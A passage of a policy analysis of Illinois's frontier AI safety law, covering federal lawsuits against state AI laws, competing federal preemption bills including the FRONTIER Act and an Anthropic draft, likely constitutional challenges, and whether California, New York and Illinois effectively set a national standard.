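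The administration's first court case concerned Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order named. xAI sued on April 9 to block that law, which aimed to prevent AI systems from discriminating in areas such as employment. The Justice Department asked to join the case two weeks later and the court agreed, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026). The department argued that the law would force developers to discriminate by race, sex and religion, violating the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. This appears to have been the first federal attempt of its kind, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). The department didn't tell Axios whether the case was part of the task force's work.

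Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being and had repealed it by July, as Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*. The lawsuit probably added to the pressure, but it wasn't the only cause. A bill legislators introduced in May was already their third attempt to rewrite the law, according to AI Law Wiki's *DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026).

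In August the department supported xAI again, in the company's suit against Minnesota's ban on tools that make fake nude images. It filed a statement of interest, which lets the federal government give its view in someone else's case (Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban*, 2026). The department created another AI task force in November, but its job is to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement, according to Dille's *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (2026).

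None of these actions targeted a law on catastrophic risk. The equal protection argument from Colorado would be hard to use against the Act because the Act doesn't require developers to consider anyone's race or sex. Senator Edly-Allen dismissed the administration's threats in June, telling the Associated Press that Illinois is "pretty independent."

### What the federal bills would do to the Act

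| Proposal | Status | Effect on the Act |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft | Released June 4, 2026 | Would suspend state laws on developing AI models for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced July 23, 2026, and sent to committee | Would probably replace the framework, transparency, audit and incident duties |
| Anthropic's draft | Disclosed October 16, 2026; under revision | Would override the Act |
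| Homeland Security shutdown bill | Introduced in July 2026 | No reported effect |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the June draft about a week after the Illinois House passed SB 315. The draft would have stopped states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

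In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with two more sponsors from each party, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The bill uses the same compute threshold as Illinois and much of the same wording. But it defines a large developer as one that, over three years, has more than $50 million in revenue and spends at least $1 billion on AI development. The federal bill would therefore cover some well-funded startups that are not subject to Illinois's heavier duties.

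The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office shows that the bill is stricter than the Act in other ways:

- Any loss of control of a frontier model counts as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. OpenAI would have had to report the attack on Hugging Face.
- Federal officials would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks.
- The largest developers would need a licensed outside organisation to judge whether their safeguards are good enough, as well as a compliance audit.
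- The Commerce Department could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.
- Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. A framework that was six months late could cost about $180 million, against $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

The bill would also stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party audits or incident reporting. The word "new" is ambiguous, and Illinois could argue that its obligations aren't new because its law was already in place when Congress acted, though the law's framework and audit duties don't begin until 2028. But Trahan's office says the clause is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so the bill's sponsors evidently want to displace them.

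Some of the Act might survive the federal bill. The summary's list of barred subjects doesn't include employee protections, and the bill would preserve generally applicable laws, such as Illinois's Whistleblower Act and its consumer fraud law. Illinois would lose control of the rules, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive reports and seek the federal penalties, which would be much larger than the Act's.

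The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would give developers a year after enactment to publish frameworks and hire auditors. If the bar on state rules took effect immediately, neither the federal government nor the states could enforce those duties during that year. The bill would also let federal officials raise the thresholds by regulation, which would reduce the number of companies covered, but not lower them.

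Anthropic's confidential draft, which Politico obtained and published on October 16, gives the government less power. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report such a risk within 72 hours of completing their assessment. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that AI companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

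Hashim (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft federal bill would override the Illinois, California and New York laws. He said it would let evaluators certify themselves and require the Commerce Department to persuade a federal court before it could stop a model. He also criticised the draft because the department could not set standards for evaluators, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He considered the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on the risks of AI that automates its own research.

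Anthropic had endorsed the Illinois audit only five months earlier. That endorsement is consistent with wanting a national law to replace state ones, but Anthropic's draft has weaker remedies than the FRONTIER Act and would take about as much power from the states. After the criticism, the company said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

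The shutdown bill would let the Department of Homeland Security turn off AI systems that it considers capable of catastrophic harm (Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*), a power Illinois officials don't have.

None of these proposals looks close to passing. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by September 17 (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, two days after the Act takes effect, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

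They will also face resistance from the states. In September, Illinois Attorney General Kwame Raoul and 25 other attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to regulate AI while preserving states' ability to oversee the industry (Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans*, 2026).

### Could a court strike the Act down?

The lack of a lawsuit is unsurprising because OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Act, and it hasn't yet imposed a duty on anyone. xAI is more likely to sue because it probably counts as a large developer and has already sued states including California, Colorado and Minnesota over their AI laws. Trade groups might sue too. One has challenged Illinois's new taxes on digital advertising and social media in state court, according to Law360's *Lawsuits Challenge New Ill. Taxes On Digital Ads, Social Media*.

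**Preemption.** Trump's executive order doesn't suspend the Act. The Constitution makes federal statutes supreme over state laws, but an executive order is mainly an instruction to the president's own officials. A federal agency can override state law by regulation, but only with authority from Congress. The order told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models. If the commission adopted one, Illinois would argue that Congress gave the commission power over broadcasting and telecommunications, not over how companies train AI.

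A challenger could also argue that the Act conflicts with existing federal law or regulates a subject that Congress has reserved for itself. This argument is weak while there is no federal statute on frontier models, but it would be much stronger if Congress passed one.

**Interstate commerce.** The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade among the states, and courts have long held that this also limits the states. A state generally can't favour its own businesses or impose a burden on interstate trade that clearly exceeds the local benefit. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* lists interstate commerce among the grounds the order gave the task force for challenging state laws.

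Illinois has a good defence because the Act treats local and out-of-state developers alike, and an audit would cost a large developer only a small share of its revenue. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped conditions, even though farmers elsewhere raise nearly all the pork Californians eat. Under that ruling, a state law isn't invalid merely because it changes how companies operate in other states.

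But California's pork law applied to sales in California, while most of the Act has no such limit. A developer with no customers in Illinois would have a better case, unless the court interpreted the whole Act as requiring a connection with Illinois.

**Compelled speech.** The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), states have more freedom to make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about their services. A model's release date and supported languages easily fit that description, but a company's assessment of whether its model could help cause mass deaths is harder to classify.

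A challenger would cite *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court blocked a California requirement that online services report on risks to children. The court objected to the state making companies give opinions about potentially harmful content. Illinois could answer that the California law pressed companies to restrict lawful speech, while the Act deals with weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Developers also write their own frameworks, so the state doesn't dictate their opinions. The decision doesn't bind federal courts in Illinois, which is in a different circuit.

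The audit requirement raises a further problem because a developer must publish an auditor's criticism on its own website. Illinois could point out that listed companies already publish their auditors' reports. The confidential summaries and incident reports are easier to defend, since regulators routinely require companies to provide information. If the challenge succeeded, a court might strike down only some of the public disclosure requirements.

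The First Amendment seems to offer the stronger objection to those disclosures, while the Commerce Clause is more useful for challenging the Act's reach outside Illinois. Neither argument would clearly invalidate the whole law.

### Do three states make a national standard?

People who argue that California, New York and Illinois can set a national standard usually cite an estimate that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market. The estimate comes from Dougherty's article on the signing for Capitol News Illinois (2026), which attributes it to lawmakers without showing a calculation. Other newspapers repeated it, including the Daily Herald, which noted that the three states have only about 20 percent of the population.

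The estimate means little without a definition of the market. If it is based on where customers are, people in the three states would have to buy more than two and a half times as much AI per person as other Americans. If it is based on where AI companies are, California could account for most of the share. Whatever the exact share, a leading developer is unlikely to give up customers in any of these states.

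Davis Wright Tremaine argued that the three states' laws set a national standard because developers offer the same models in those states and everywhere else. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* says many companies will probably follow the strictest common rules wherever their customers live. OpenAI has called the emerging system "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*.

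The claim is most convincing for published documents. If a developer writes one framework for all three states, people in Ohio can read the same document. An Illinois auditor who checks whether the company followed it will produce evidence that California and New York can use. But Ohio's attorney general can't enforce the Act, and Ohio doesn't receive incident reports.

The laws also still differ in ways that require separate work:

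| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from 2028 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | Yes |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Protections for covered employees | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

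A company can handle some of these differences by following the strictest rule everywhere, such as a 72-hour deadline. Registration still requires separate filings in New York and Illinois. The laws could also become more different, since New York's office can write further rules without a vote of the legislature.

More states may also pass frontier AI laws. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts among the signs of an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks. But Illinois appears to be the only state that has enacted a yearly compliance audit requirement for frontier developers. A pending New York bill would add one, and Virginia is still studying whether to license independent verifiers.

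### Who should decide for the country

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object to large states setting national policy. Their *Blue States Plot to Defeat Trump's AI Policy Vision*, written before Illinois passed the Act, argued that legislators in California, Colorado, Illinois and New York were imposing their will on everyone else. These four states accounted for almost a quarter of the more than 1,000 AI bills then under consideration. On this view, an Illinois law can change a Texan's AI products even though the Texan can't vote in Illinois.

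Frazier and Thierer also argued that conflicting state rules would slow innovation and burden startups. They cited a forecast that Colorado's law would cause the state's technology sector to lose more than 30,000 jobs and $5.5 billion in output. They complained that a new industry of "AI auditors" was already emerging, and said existing consumer protection and civil rights laws were enough. They wanted Congress to set one national standard that overrides state laws.

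Their economic evidence doesn't apply well to the Act, because Colorado's law covered many businesses that develop or use AI, while Illinois requires audits from about five very large companies. Existing consumer protection laws also don't generally require a developer to report that it has lost control of a model. Republicans also supported the Act. The Illinois House passed it 110–0, and Republican leaders in both chambers co-sponsored it. Even the conservative American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

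The democratic objection is harder to answer. Supporters can reply that companies choose to apply one set of practices nationwide, and that Congress can override the states whenever it agrees on a law. But Illinois could have partly answered the objection by limiting the whole Act to models that developers build, offer or use in the state.

Section 35 prevents a patchwork of local rules within Illinois by reserving the regulation of frontier models to the state and denying that power to home-rule cities and counties. Chicago therefore can't require OpenAI to undergo a second audit. It is less clear whether Chicago could regulate how local employers use a chatbot built on a frontier model, because that rule would govern the employer, not the model's developer. The Senate deleted a separate sentence that would have barred local rules on AI disclosures in commercial messages, which suggests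 legislators meant to leave cities some room to regulate how businesses use AI.
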